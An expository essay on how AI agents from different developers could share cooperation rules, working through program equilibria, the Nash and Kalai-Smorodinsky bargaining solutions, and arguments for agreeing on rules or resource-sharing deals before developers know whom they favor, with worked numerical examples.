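# Agreeing on Cooperation Rules for AI Agents Before Developers Know Whom the Rules Will Favor

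## The choice of cooperation rules and the argument for settling it early

A cooperation rule specifies how AI agents should divide gains, which demands are fair, and what to do when they disagree. Agents need one when they come from different developers and negotiate for different principals, the people or companies they represent. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can usually find many deals that leave both principals better off than no deal, but some of those deals are better for the buyer and others for the seller. If the developers gave their agents different notions of fairness, each agent may reject an offer that is generous by the other's standard, and both principals lose a deal they would have accepted.

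No cooperation rule suits every party equally well, so parties have reason to bargain over which one to adopt. How a party fares depends on its bargaining position, meaning what it can obtain or threaten without an agreement and how much it gains from each possible rule. The argument for settling the rule early is that developers should agree before they deploy their agents, because none of them yet knows its position well enough to say which rule favors it. Similar reasoning appears in decision theory and in the study of treaties and constitutions, though the ignorance does not always have the same source.

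### Why agents that can read each other still need a rule

Software can show the other side how it will behave in a way that a human negotiator cannot, and this transparency might seem to solve the problem. Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

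*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes how cooperation can be stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when players submit programs to play for them. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, the two copies cooperate. A player who switched to a defecting program would face defection in return, so neither has a reason to switch.

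Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004, also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the level to which the other players can hold it down. Many outcomes meet this condition. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide a sum, and either can reduce both shares to nothing by refusing. An even split is a program equilibrium outcome, but so is giving one side nine-tenths, and so are divisions that waste part of the money. Because the agents can read each other's programs, each of these outcomes is stable once they reach it, but they must still reach the same one. This separate problem, called equilibrium selection, is hard when the parties rank the outcomes differently.

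Some problems with programs that read each other's code come from brittle design. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Researchers have found more robust designs. One kind of program cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate. Another simulates its counterpart and copies the result, with a small chance of cooperating outright so that the simulations do not nest forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether programs with different robust designs still cooperate with each other, and reports that the various proof-based programs do. But these results all concern a game with one obvious cooperative outcome.

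Language models have since moved program games out of pure theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, even after they replaced class names that gave the strategies away. They also had models write programs against one another over repeated rounds, and found that populations of these programs settled into approximate program equilibria. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the strategies are written in plain prose and a language model interprets them, so the players don't need to share a programming language. Reading the other side's strategy is becoming easy, but that does not make selection any easier.

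*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé 2024) gives a case in which selection fails between programs that read each other perfectly. Two AI assistants must pick a time for a meeting. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. Both value slot 3 at 1 and failing to meet at 0. Suppose each principal expects the other to submit a program that accepts the counterpart's favorite slot if the counterpart's code demands it unconditionally, and otherwise demands its own principal's favorite. The best reply is a program that demands its principal's favorite unconditionally, so both principals submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

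Their remedy is renegotiation. Each program works out what the default programs would do and, if the result is wasteful, moves to an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one, provided the other program names the same improvement. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. For the two principals, that payoff is 1 each, as at slot 3, instead of zero. Renegotiation leaves open the choice between slot 1 and slot 2, which a cooperation rule has to settle.

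### Bach or Stravinsky

The standard model of this predicament is the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to hear a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather sit through the wrong composer in company than hear the right one alone. In a game of pure coordination the friends also have to end up in the same hall, but neither cares which. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, set these two games beside an asymmetric variant, with the following payoffs to the first and second player:

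| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric variant | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a pure coordination game, the players can coordinate by talking beforehand, because if one proposes "Bach", the other has no reason to object. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players prefer different outcomes, so the same proposal starts a negotiation. In the symmetric version, a natural solution is still to toss a coin that both players can see. Each player's expected payoff is then 2.5, and the coin toss is optimal under every impartial measure of joint welfare, meaning one that ignores which player is which.

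The asymmetric variant has no such solution. Bach gives the larger total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. A fair coin flip between the two gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their expected payoffs. A reasonable principle supports each choice, and Stastny and colleagues call the conflict between such principles normative disagreement.

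They also demonstrated the failure in trained agents. They trained pairs of agents together, using two learning methods that usually produce cooperation, and then matched agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar grid game, these new pairs typically cooperated. In the asymmetric bargaining games, the new pairs performed somewhat worse when both agents pursued the same notion of joint welfare, and much worse when they pursued different ones. Because these are small simulated games, the result is evidence that the failure can occur, but weak evidence of how often it would occur between commercial agents.

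Stastny and colleagues also tested flexible agents, which could switch among several welfare measures when they noticed that the other agent was using a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets of acceptable measures did not overlap. But a flexible agent facing a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's rule. Every developer would therefore like the other developers' agents to be flexible and has a motive to bind its own agent first, which leads to a commitment race.

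### Two rules for ten units of money

Economists have precise candidates for a rule, called bargaining solutions. A bargaining solution is a formula that picks one division of the gains for every bargaining problem, based on the outcomes the parties could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For two parties, let *x* be a party's payoff, *d* its payoff at the disagreement point, and *a* the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than at disagreement. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the solution that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, (*x₁* − *d₁*)(*x₂* − *d₂*). Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived another solution from different conditions. It picks the efficient outcome that gives each party the same fraction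 of the most it could have gained, so that (*x₁* − *d₁*)/(*a₁* − *d₁*) equals (*x₂* − *d₂*)/(*a₂* − *d₂*).

Suppose two agents divide 10 units of money, one of them can use at most 4, and both get zero if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their shares. That product grows as the division becomes more equal, so the solution is 6 and 4, the most equal division possible under that limit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction *f* of the most it could have gained, which is 10 for one agent and 4 for the other. So 10*f* + 4*f* = 10, which makes *f* 5/7 and the shares 7.14 and 2.86.

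| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Party without the cap | 6 | 7.14 |
| Capped party | 4 | 2.86 |
| Expected money at even odds | 5 | 5 |
| Expected square root of money at even odds | 2.22 | 2.18 |

Neither formula contains a mistake that would settle the argument. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, lists what they share: both leave no possible joint improvement unused, treat identical parties identically, and do not depend on the scale used to measure a party's utility. They differ on one further condition. Nash required that removing options nobody was going to choose should not change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky required instead that a party should never lose when the possibilities expand in its favor. If a looser cap let the second agent use up to 6 units, the Nash solution would be 5 and 5, the same as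 with no cap, because the cap removes only divisions that the solution would not have chosen anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would be 6.25 and 3.75, because the cap lowers the most the second agent could gain from 10 to 6.

Now take a developer that must choose between the two rules before it knows whether its agent will be the capped one, and suppose the odds are even. It expects 5 units under either rule. If it cares only about expected money it is indifferent, and so is its rival, and the choice of rule is a game of pure coordination. If it is risk-averse, valuing money at its square root, it prefers the Nash rule, 2.22 to 2.18, because 6 and 4 lie closer together than 7.14 and 2.86. The rival faces the same odds and reaches the same ranking. (Both solutions are supposed to work on the parties' valuations and not on money as such, but here the divisions come out the same either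 way.)

Once the developers learn their positions, they no longer agree on a rule. The uncapped party gets 19 percent more under Kalai-Smorodinsky than under Nash, while the capped party gets 40 percent more under Nash. The renegotiating programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues would not resolve this disagreement. Every efficient division gives the uncapped party at least 6 units, and some give the capped party nothing, so the programs guarantee 6 units to the uncapped party and none to the capped party, and the two rules divide the remaining 4 units differently.

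Failing to choose a common rule can do more harm than choosing the worse one. If the uncapped agent insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the capped agent on its Nash share, their demands add up to 11.14 units when only 10 are available, and both get zero. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes the same problem in a proposal for defusing threats. Each agent commits to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split, which is calculated using a bargaining solution. Neither has to act on its threat if both use the same solution, but the scheme can break down if they use different ones or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

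### The timing argument

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges argued for leaving this choice to present-day developers. The article, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, deals with extreme cases in which powerful AI systems fail to reach a bargain and the result resembles a war between states.

Torges argues that leaving the choice to the agents, who will later be far more capable than their makers, leads to a regress. Any bargaining solution the agents might adopt favors one of them, so choosing a solution is another bargaining problem, and any method for settling that one would favor somebody too. Intelligence does not help much if no answer is uniquely rational. Training may also have fixed an agent's idea of fairness by then. Human upbringing seems to have a similar effect, judging by the ultimatum game, in which one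 player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Average offers were typically 42 to 48 percent among Western students but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Torges allows that advanced systems might reason their way to axioms they all find acceptable, but sees no guarantee that training would favor such reasoning.

There are three reasons to think that developers are better placed. The main one is that they are very unsure whom any arrangement would favor. Present-day developers know less than later agents would about their own values, which bargaining solution they would prefer, and what each agreement would lead to, so the expected values of the different agreements are closer together. They are much surer that avoiding conflict is worth a great deal. To them, the situation therefore looks more like pure coordination than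 like the game Bach or Stravinsky, and talk alone may be enough to reach agreement. In the ten-unit example, the gap between the two rules at even odds is about 2 percent of what either is worth to a risk-averse developer, while having no common rule could leave it with nothing.

Those figures assume even odds, however, and developers can be uncertain without thinking the odds are even. A developer may be deeply unsure how its agents will fare and still think it more likely than not that they will be the ones without the cap. It would then prefer one rule, and a rival that shares its estimate may prefer the opposite one. The argument works only if developers cannot tell which of them a rule will favor, and it is not enough that they cannot tell how much the rule will matter.

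The argument's next support is aversion to catastrophe. Most people feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, and they respond weakly to differences in scale among very large numbers. Human negotiators are therefore likely to care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting a better deal, a tendency Torges expects to be weaker in AI systems. People who dread a breakdown will still dread it after learning which rule favors them, so this support would hold even once developers know whom the rules favor. It would fail if they handed the negotiation to an agent without the human bias.

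Finally, human negotiators may not know the range of possible deals. Here Torges relies on the political scientist Oran Young, whose *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) asks why states set up institutions for some cross-border problems but fail to do so for seemingly similar ones. In Young's model of "institutional bargaining", negotiators who don't know all the efficient deals have to search for arrangements that would help everyone, which makes a long stalemate over how to divide the gains less likely. If they knew all the efficient deals, he reasoned, they would turn at once to the one that suits them best and to the threats and commitments that might secure it.

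Young acknowledged that such negotiators may "leave feasible joint gains on the table". Suppose neither of the two agents' developers has noticed that one agent can use only 4 units. They agree on 5 each, and the capped agent wastes one unit, so the outcome is worth 5 and 4 when 6 and 4 was available. That is worse than the efficient deal but much better than zero. Torges accepts this loss because the aim is to prevent disasters. But Young's negotiators don't know which deals exist, and a developer could be ignorant of that while still knowing that it is the stronger party.

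How much the argument achieves also depends on what happens if some conflict of interest remains. Torges considers the case where the developers are still playing Bach or Stravinsky. If one chooses first and the other can see the choice, the second adopts the same rule, because it prefers a shared rule it dislikes to no shared rule. If they choose at the same time, as in a close race, they may or may not pick the same rule. If they release new systems repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out for a few rounds, hoping the other will switch. Coordination looks nearly assured only when one developer is clearly ahead.

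Developers cannot write a bargaining solution directly into a network with current training methods, so Torges suggests that they agree early on things that shape behavior indirectly: a shared measure of joint welfare to train toward, common instructions for the people who rate an agent's conduct in negotiations, or written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining. A more drastic alternative is to build a single joint system, which removes the bargaining between agents, but the developers would still have to divide control and profits.

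### Where the ignorance comes from

The argument for settling the rules early relies on the developers' actual ignorance. They have to agree while neither knows whose agent will be capped. Once a developer learns that its agents have no cap, it loses its reason to accept the Nash rule, and the developers can't return to their earlier ignorance by meeting again.

Constitutional design creates ignorance by making rules general and lasting. Suppose both developers already know whose agent is capped in today's dispute. A rule for that dispute alone will divide them, but a rule for every dispute between their agents over the next twenty years may not, because either side could be the capped party in many of them. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this partial ignorance of how a general and lasting rule will affect oneself the veil of uncertainty. The ignorance is real,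 whereas the philosopher John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose principles as though they did not know their place in society. The veil of uncertainty lasts as long as the rule stays general and hard to change, so in principle the parties can create one even after they know whom a rule for today's dispute would favor. It depends on the future being unpredictable, so it will not work on a party that expects to be uncapped in nearly every dispute.

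An agent that uses updateless reasoning follows the policy that looked best under its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it learned its own situation, even if it now knows for certain that it has no cap. With even prior odds and square-root valuations, it takes 6 units under the Nash rule and passes up the 7.14 that Kalai-Smorodinsky would have given it. The agent must therefore be one that will act against what it now knows to be its interest, and its counterpart's prior must lead to the same rule, but the rule doesn't have to be general or settled early.

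## Bargaining theory: what is gained by agreeing before positions are known

Economists have studied the timing of agreements since at least 1981, usually by applying the same bargaining solution before and after the facts are known. They compare what each party would get by settling early, based on what the parties expect, with what it would get on average by waiting. Settling early can leave everyone better off. But under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, it can also leave one party worse off, which gives that party a reason to wait.

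### When the disagreement point is uncertain

Suppose two parties know which outcomes they could reach together, but not what each would get if they failed to agree. They can wait until they learn the disagreement point, or they can settle now and treat the average of the possible disagreement points as the real one. A bargaining solution satisfies disagreement point concavity if settling now leaves each party at least as well off, in expectation, as waiting. Let *F*(*X*, *d*) stand for the payoffs that the solution picks when *X* is the set of feasible outcomes and *d* is the disagreement point. If the disagreement point will turn out to be *d* with probability *q* and *e* otherwise, the condition for each party is

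*F*(*X*, *qd* + (1 − *q*)*e*) ≥ *qF*(*X*, *d*) + (1 − *q*)*F*(*X*, *e*).

The ten-unit example shows how a solution can fail this test. Two agents again divide 10 units of money, and one of them can use at most 4, but this time both value money in proportion to its amount. If they fail to agree, the capped agent gets nothing. The uncapped agent is equally likely to get nothing or to have an outside offer worth 4, so its expected disagreement payoff is 2. The table lists the uncapped agent's payoff first and includes a third rule, the egalitarian solution, which picks the highest payoffs that give both agents the same gain over the disagreement point.

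| | No outside offer | Outside offer of 4 | Average if they wait | If they settle now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6, 4 | 7, 3 | 6.5, 3.5 | 6, 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.14, 2.86 | 7.6, 2.4 | 7.37, 2.63 | 7.33, 2.67 |
| Egalitarian | 4, 4 | 7, 3 | 5.5, 3.5 | 6, 4 |

Under the Nash solution, the uncapped agent loses half a unit by settling now. A guaranteed outside offer worth 2 would gain it nothing, because the cap already leaves it with 6. An offer worth 4 would raise its share to 7, so waiting keeps open the chance of a higher share at no risk. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the uncapped agent also loses by settling now, but much less. Under the egalitarian solution, both agents are better off settling now.

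The egalitarian solution always satisfies the condition. Suppose the parties could each gain *g* over one disagreement point and *h* over the other. A lottery between those two outcomes gives each party the average of *g* and *h* over the average disagreement point, so settling now must give them at least that much. The same reasoning covers the proportional solutions, which fix some other ratio between the parties' gains, such as two to one. *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) extended these to a wider class, the directional solutions. *Endogenously Proportional Bargaining Solutions* (Saglam, 2012) defines them as solutions whose ratio may vary with the set of feasible outcomes but not with the disagreement point. *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (Bossert and Peters, 2022) characterized the proportional solutions using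 a weaker form of the condition.

The Nash solution has a more limited property of this kind. If the disagreement point moves part of the way straight toward the agreed outcome, the outcome doesn't change. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* derives the Nash solution mainly from this requirement. The property makes the timing of the agreement irrelevant in one special case, where the parties don't know whether a breakdown would leave them with their old disagreement payoffs or with the payoffs they would have agreed on, perhaps because an arbitrator might impose those payoffs.

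*Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterizes a family of "linear" solutions that includes the Nash, egalitarian, lexicographic egalitarian and Kalai-Rosenthal solutions. The lexicographic egalitarian solution starts from equal gains, then increases either party's gain as far as possible without reducing the other's. The Kalai-Rosenthal solution resembles Kalai-Smorodinsky, but it uses the most each party could get without requiring that the other do at least as well as at disagreement (Thomson, 2022, *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*). All four have the straight-line property. Kalai-Smorodinsky does not, because moving the disagreement point changes the maximum gains it relies on.

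A solution can belong to this family without satisfying disagreement point concavity. In the example, the egalitarian solution wastes 2 units when there is no outside offer, because the capped agent can't use more than 4 and the other agent may not get more than the capped one. The lexicographic version gives those 2 units to the uncapped agent. Its payoffs then match the Nash row, so the uncapped agent again prefers to wait.

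Another drawback of the egalitarian solution is that it compares one party's gains with the other's, so rescaling one party's utility changes the outcome. Such rescaling does not change the outcome under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, treats comparisons of gains between parties as the central philosophical idea behind the proportional solutions. Developers could easily compare gains when their agents divide money, but this would be harder when one agent is bargaining for a lower price and the other for the privacy of its principal's data.

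All of this assumes that parties judge an uncertain gain by its average. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, asked what happens if each party looks only at its worst case. They proved that a solution then leaves room for joint improvement before the facts are known, unless the parties' gains rise and fall together as the disagreement point changes. When they don't, one party's bad case is the other's good case, and each could give up a little in its good case to improve the other's bad one. This trade is insurance, and the parties can make it only while neither knows which case it is in. If each party looks only at its best case, every solution leaves room for joint improvement before the facts are known.

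### Myerson's timing theorems

Parties may also be uncertain about what they can achieve together. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about rules that select an outcome from a set of feasible payoffs. Suppose one of two sets will turn out to be feasible. Parties who plan ahead can choose an outcome for each case, and they care about the average of the two. They therefore face a separate bargaining problem, in which the feasible payoffs are averages of one outcome from each set.

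Myerson's first theorem concerns linearity, the requirement that agreeing in advance give everyone exactly what they would get on average by waiting. The theorem shows that any linear rule that leaves no room for joint improvement must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. Utilitarian rules are linear because the plan with the highest expected sum picks the highest sum in each case. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) completed the result for two parties by showing that the only such rules are utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

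This theorem would leave developers little choice if they wanted a rule under which nobody could ever gain by hurrying or stalling. A utilitarian rule is based on feasible payoffs, without regard to what each party could get alone. It can give a party less than its disagreement payoff if that raises the total, and that party would refuse the rule unless already bound to follow it.

The other theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity. Early agreement can then help a party, but, in Rachmilevitch's reading, nobody should suffer from it. Myerson combined concavity with Pareto optimality, which requires that no other outcome be better for everyone, and with Nash's condition that removing unchosen options should not change the outcome. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy all three. The Nash solution satisfies Pareto optimality and Nash's condition but is neither utilitarian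 nor egalitarian, so under it early agreement must sometimes hurt a party.

In the ten-unit example, suppose that both agents get zero if they fail to agree, that the first agent certainly has no cap, and that the second is equally likely to have a cap of 4 or none. If they wait to learn which and then apply the Nash solution, they get either 6 and 4 or 5 and 5, which averages 5.5 and 4.5. If they apply the Nash solution to their average payoffs now, they get 5 each on average, with the second agent taking 4 when it has the cap and 6 when it doesn't. Agreeing early therefore lowers the first agent's average by half a unit. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, its average would fall from 6.07 to 5.88, and under the egalitarian solution, both agents' averages would rise from 4.5 to 5.

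The agent whose position is secure would rather wait. If each agent is equally likely to be the capped one, each expects 5 units under the Nash solution whether they settle now or later, so neither loses by settling now. But a developer that knows its own agents will never have a cap may be worse off with an early deal, however little anyone knows about its rival's agents.

Parties that disagree about the odds can still make a narrower kind of early agreement. Rachmilevitch considers two parties who know their disagreement point but are waiting to learn whether extra options will become feasible. Because negotiations might collapse before then, they would like to sign an interim contract that improves what each gets in that case, but they will hesitate if it also shifts the final bargain. Suppose the two agents guarantee themselves a floor of 1 unit each while they wait to learn whether the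 second one has the cap. Under the egalitarian solution, the final division is the same with or without the floor. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the floor raises a capped agent's final share from 2.86 to 3.18, so the other agent has a reason to refuse it.

Rachmilevitch proved that, under some weak conditions that all the major solutions meet, only the proportional solutions always allow a harmless floor. The Nash solution allows one in this example, but not always. Unlike disagreement point concavity and Myerson's conditions, this result does not require the parties to agree on probabilities. Two developers with incompatible forecasts could therefore agree now on how their agents should behave when negotiations fail, and decide later how to divide the gains.

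### How early information destroys insurance

Risk aversion gives the parties another reason to agree before they know their positions. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay by Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, illustrates this with two equally likely states of the world. In one, A has 100 units of resources and B has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each party's utility is the square root of its resources. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, the same as it would get from 56.25 units for certain. If they agree to share equally, each has 62.5 units in either state, for a utility of 7.91.

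Suppose that a public report reveals the true state before they sign. Whoever holds 100 units then has no reason to share them, and each party's prospects, judged from before the report, fall back to 7.5. Both would have given up some units to delay it. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described in 1971 how public information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured one another. The same report would do no harm after they signed. For developers, the deadline is the test result or product launch that reveals whose agents will be stronger, and it could come well before deployment.

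Information also has uses that can outweigh the lost insurance. For example, developers who know about a cap can avoid giving an agent money it can't spend. The report about A and B doesn't help anyone produce or save anything, so it only reveals a winner. Much of what developers will learn about their agents will both reveal winners and help them produce or save something.

### A contest for nearly everything

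Forethought uses the same reasoning to argue that major powers should agree early to share future resources, and notes that the argument could also apply to companies. In its model, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take nearly everything. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each side values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so it values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

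Let *p* be the chance that the United States wins. Since log₁₀ 10,000 is 4 and log₁₀ 1 is 0, its expected utility without a deal is 4*p*. A guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units would be worth the same to it. China's guaranteed equivalent is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). At even odds, each side would therefore trade its place in the contest for anything above 10² = 100 units, although its expected winnings are about 5,000. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept:

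*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

At even odds the surplus is 9,800 units, or 98 percent of the total. It falls to 60 percent when one side has a 0.9 chance of winning, to 37 percent at 0.95 and to 9 percent at 0.99. All of the surplus comes from removing the risk. The deal creates no resources, because about 10,000 units would also have remained after a contest.

Some deal remains possible until one side is certain to win, but the terms increasingly favor the likely winner as its odds improve. At even odds, each side would accept as little as 1 percent of the total. With a 0.99 chance of winning, the leader demands at least 91 percent. Both sides accept an even split when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92, because the leader's guaranteed equivalent is then no more than 5,000 units.

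The odds could move back toward even, which would enlarge the surplus, but rational parties with the same information can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, since they would already have adjusted their estimate. Today's *p* is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible values, which makes *p* a martingale. The surplus is also a strictly concave function of *p*, with second derivative −16(ln 10)²(10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))), so a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move toward them increases it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never above its value at the average, so the expected surplus can only fall. If *p* is 0.9 today and will be 0.81 or 0.99 next year with equal odds, the surplus is 6,016 now and will be 8,256 or 879 next year, an average of 4,568.

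The case for dealing early is less obvious for the leader. Suppose the sides always divide the surplus evenly. A deal at 0.9 gives the leader 6,989 units and the trailing side 3,011. If they wait for next year's news, the leader will get either 5,866 or 9,560, an average of 7,713, so it has a reason to hold out. The trailing side will get either 4,134 or 440, an average of 2,287, so it loses on average by waiting, even though the odds could swing back toward it.

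The leader has no reason to hold out if the sides can change how they divide the surplus. Their shares add up to 10,000 whatever the news turns out to be, so they can agree today on the averages, 7,713 for the leader and 2,287 for the trailing side. Both are risk-averse and prefer the certain amount to the gamble. The leader would accept anything above 7,488 today, and the trailing side anything above 1,349. The leader's extra share is a side payment for giving up the leverage it expected to gain. Forethought concludes that both sides should make a deal as early as possible, even when one is already well ahead.

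### What the result depends on

The gain from avoiding the contest depends heavily on how risk-averse the parties are. If each side's utility is the square root of its resources, a side with chance *p* of winning values the contest at (1 + 99*p*)² guaranteed units. If the parties care only about the expected amount, each values the contest at its average payoff, and they gain nothing by avoiding it.

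| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility | Surplus, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,800 | 4,900 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6,016 | 1,763 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 879 | 193 | 0 |

With square-root utility, both sides accept an even split only when *p* is between about 0.30 and 0.70. The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the surplus under logarithmic utility would be 8,000 at even odds and about 3,530 when *p* is 0.9. A company that loses a commercial race usually keeps far more than a ten-thousandth of what the winner gets, and many of its shareholders also own shares in its rivals. The logarithmic figures therefore probably overstate how much AI developers would gain from sharing this kind of risk.

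When a contest destroys something, the parties have a reason to settle that has nothing to do with risk. If fighting destroyed a tenth of the winner's 10,000 units, even risk-neutral parties would together gain about 1,000 units by settling, whatever their odds of winning. Disputes between AI agents resemble this case more than Forethought's contest. When two agents fail to reach a deal because their rules are incompatible, both principals lose, and the loss does not shrink as they learn who is stronger.

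The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, though a deal is still possible if both are somewhat optimistic. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, each demands 3,981 units, and 10,000 is enough to satisfy both. If each puts it at 0.95, their demands add up to about 12,600 and no deal is possible. With square-root utility, no deal is possible once each side puts its own chance above about 0.70. Shared information also matters to the argument against delay, because a side that expects next year's news to favor it does not treat *p* as a martingale and may wait for terms it thinks the other side will soon have to accept.

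The case for agreeing early also assumes side payments and enforcement. The leader in the example agrees early only because the trailing side can offer it a larger share, which is easy when resources are divisible and harder when the parties are choosing between a few fixed rules. A deal signed at even odds is worth little if the winner can ignore it later. One reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the essay, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. Another reader, responding to the same summary on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that some kinds of agents could compensate the unlucky afterward without having signed anything, which is close to updateless reasoning.

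In the model, the parties gain nothing by waiting because they learn only who won. The model therefore leaves out what Forethought regards as the main worry about early deals, which is that people may commit themselves before they understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the property. Forethought proposes limiting the fraction of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 percent, and letting arbitrators void deals that were clearly mistaken given the information available at the time. Both safeguards reduce the harm from a mistaken deal, but they also reduce the insurance that an early deal provides.

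### Choosing between two rules as the odds shift

Forethought's model compares a deal with no deal. The timing argument for cooperation rules also requires developers to agree on which rule to adopt, and that agreement is more fragile. In the earlier example, two developers must choose between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, and both have square-root valuations and a disagreement payoff of zero. Here, *p* is now the chance that developer A's agent is the uncapped one, and B's chance is 1 − *p*.

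If A's agent turns out to be uncapped, the Nash rule gives it 6 units instead of 7.14, a loss of √7.14 − √6 = 0.223 in A's valuation. If its agent has the cap, the Nash rule gives it 4 units instead of 2.86, a gain of √4 − √2.86 = 0.310. A therefore prefers the Nash rule if 0.310(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.223*p*, which is true when *p* is below about 0.58. By the same calculation, B prefers the Nash rule only if *p* is above about 0.42. They therefore agree on the better rule only when *p* is between about 0.42 and 0.58, where both prefer the Nash rule.

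The next table shows how much each developer loses under the other's favorite rule. For each rule, it lists the guaranteed amount of money that each developer would value equally.

| Chance that A is uncapped | A, Nash | A, Kalai-Smorodinsky | B, Nash | B, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.95 | 4.76 | 4.95 | 4.76 |
| 0.6 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 4.75 | 4.34 |
| 0.7 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 4.56 | 3.94 |
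| 0.9 | 5.78 | 6.63 | 4.18 | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 6.00 | 7.14 | 4.00 | 2.86 |

The conflict is slight at first. At 0.6, A loses only about 0.05 units under the Nash rule compared with its favorite, while B would lose about 0.41 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, so B could compensate A and still come out ahead. At 0.9, A would want about 0.85 units in compensation and B would give up at most about 0.98, which leaves only about 0.13 to bargain over. Once the positions are certain, A's loss and B's gain are both 1.14 units, and no transfer can make both of them prefer the Nash rule. The joint advantage of the Nash rule shrinks as the odds diverge, as the surplus does in Forethought's model.

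The range of 0.42 to 0.58 is much narrower than Forethought's 0.08 to 0.92, partly because the first assumes square-root utility and the second assumes logarithmic utility. With square roots in both models, the developers agree on the Nash rule from 0.42 to 0.58 and the two powers accept an even split from 0.30 to 0.70. With logarithms in both, the ranges are 0.34 to 0.66 and 0.08 to 0.92. The developers' range also depends on the size of the cap. If the capped agent could use only 2 units, the two solutions would be closer together, and developers with square-root valuations would agree on the Nash rule from about 0.32 to 0.68.

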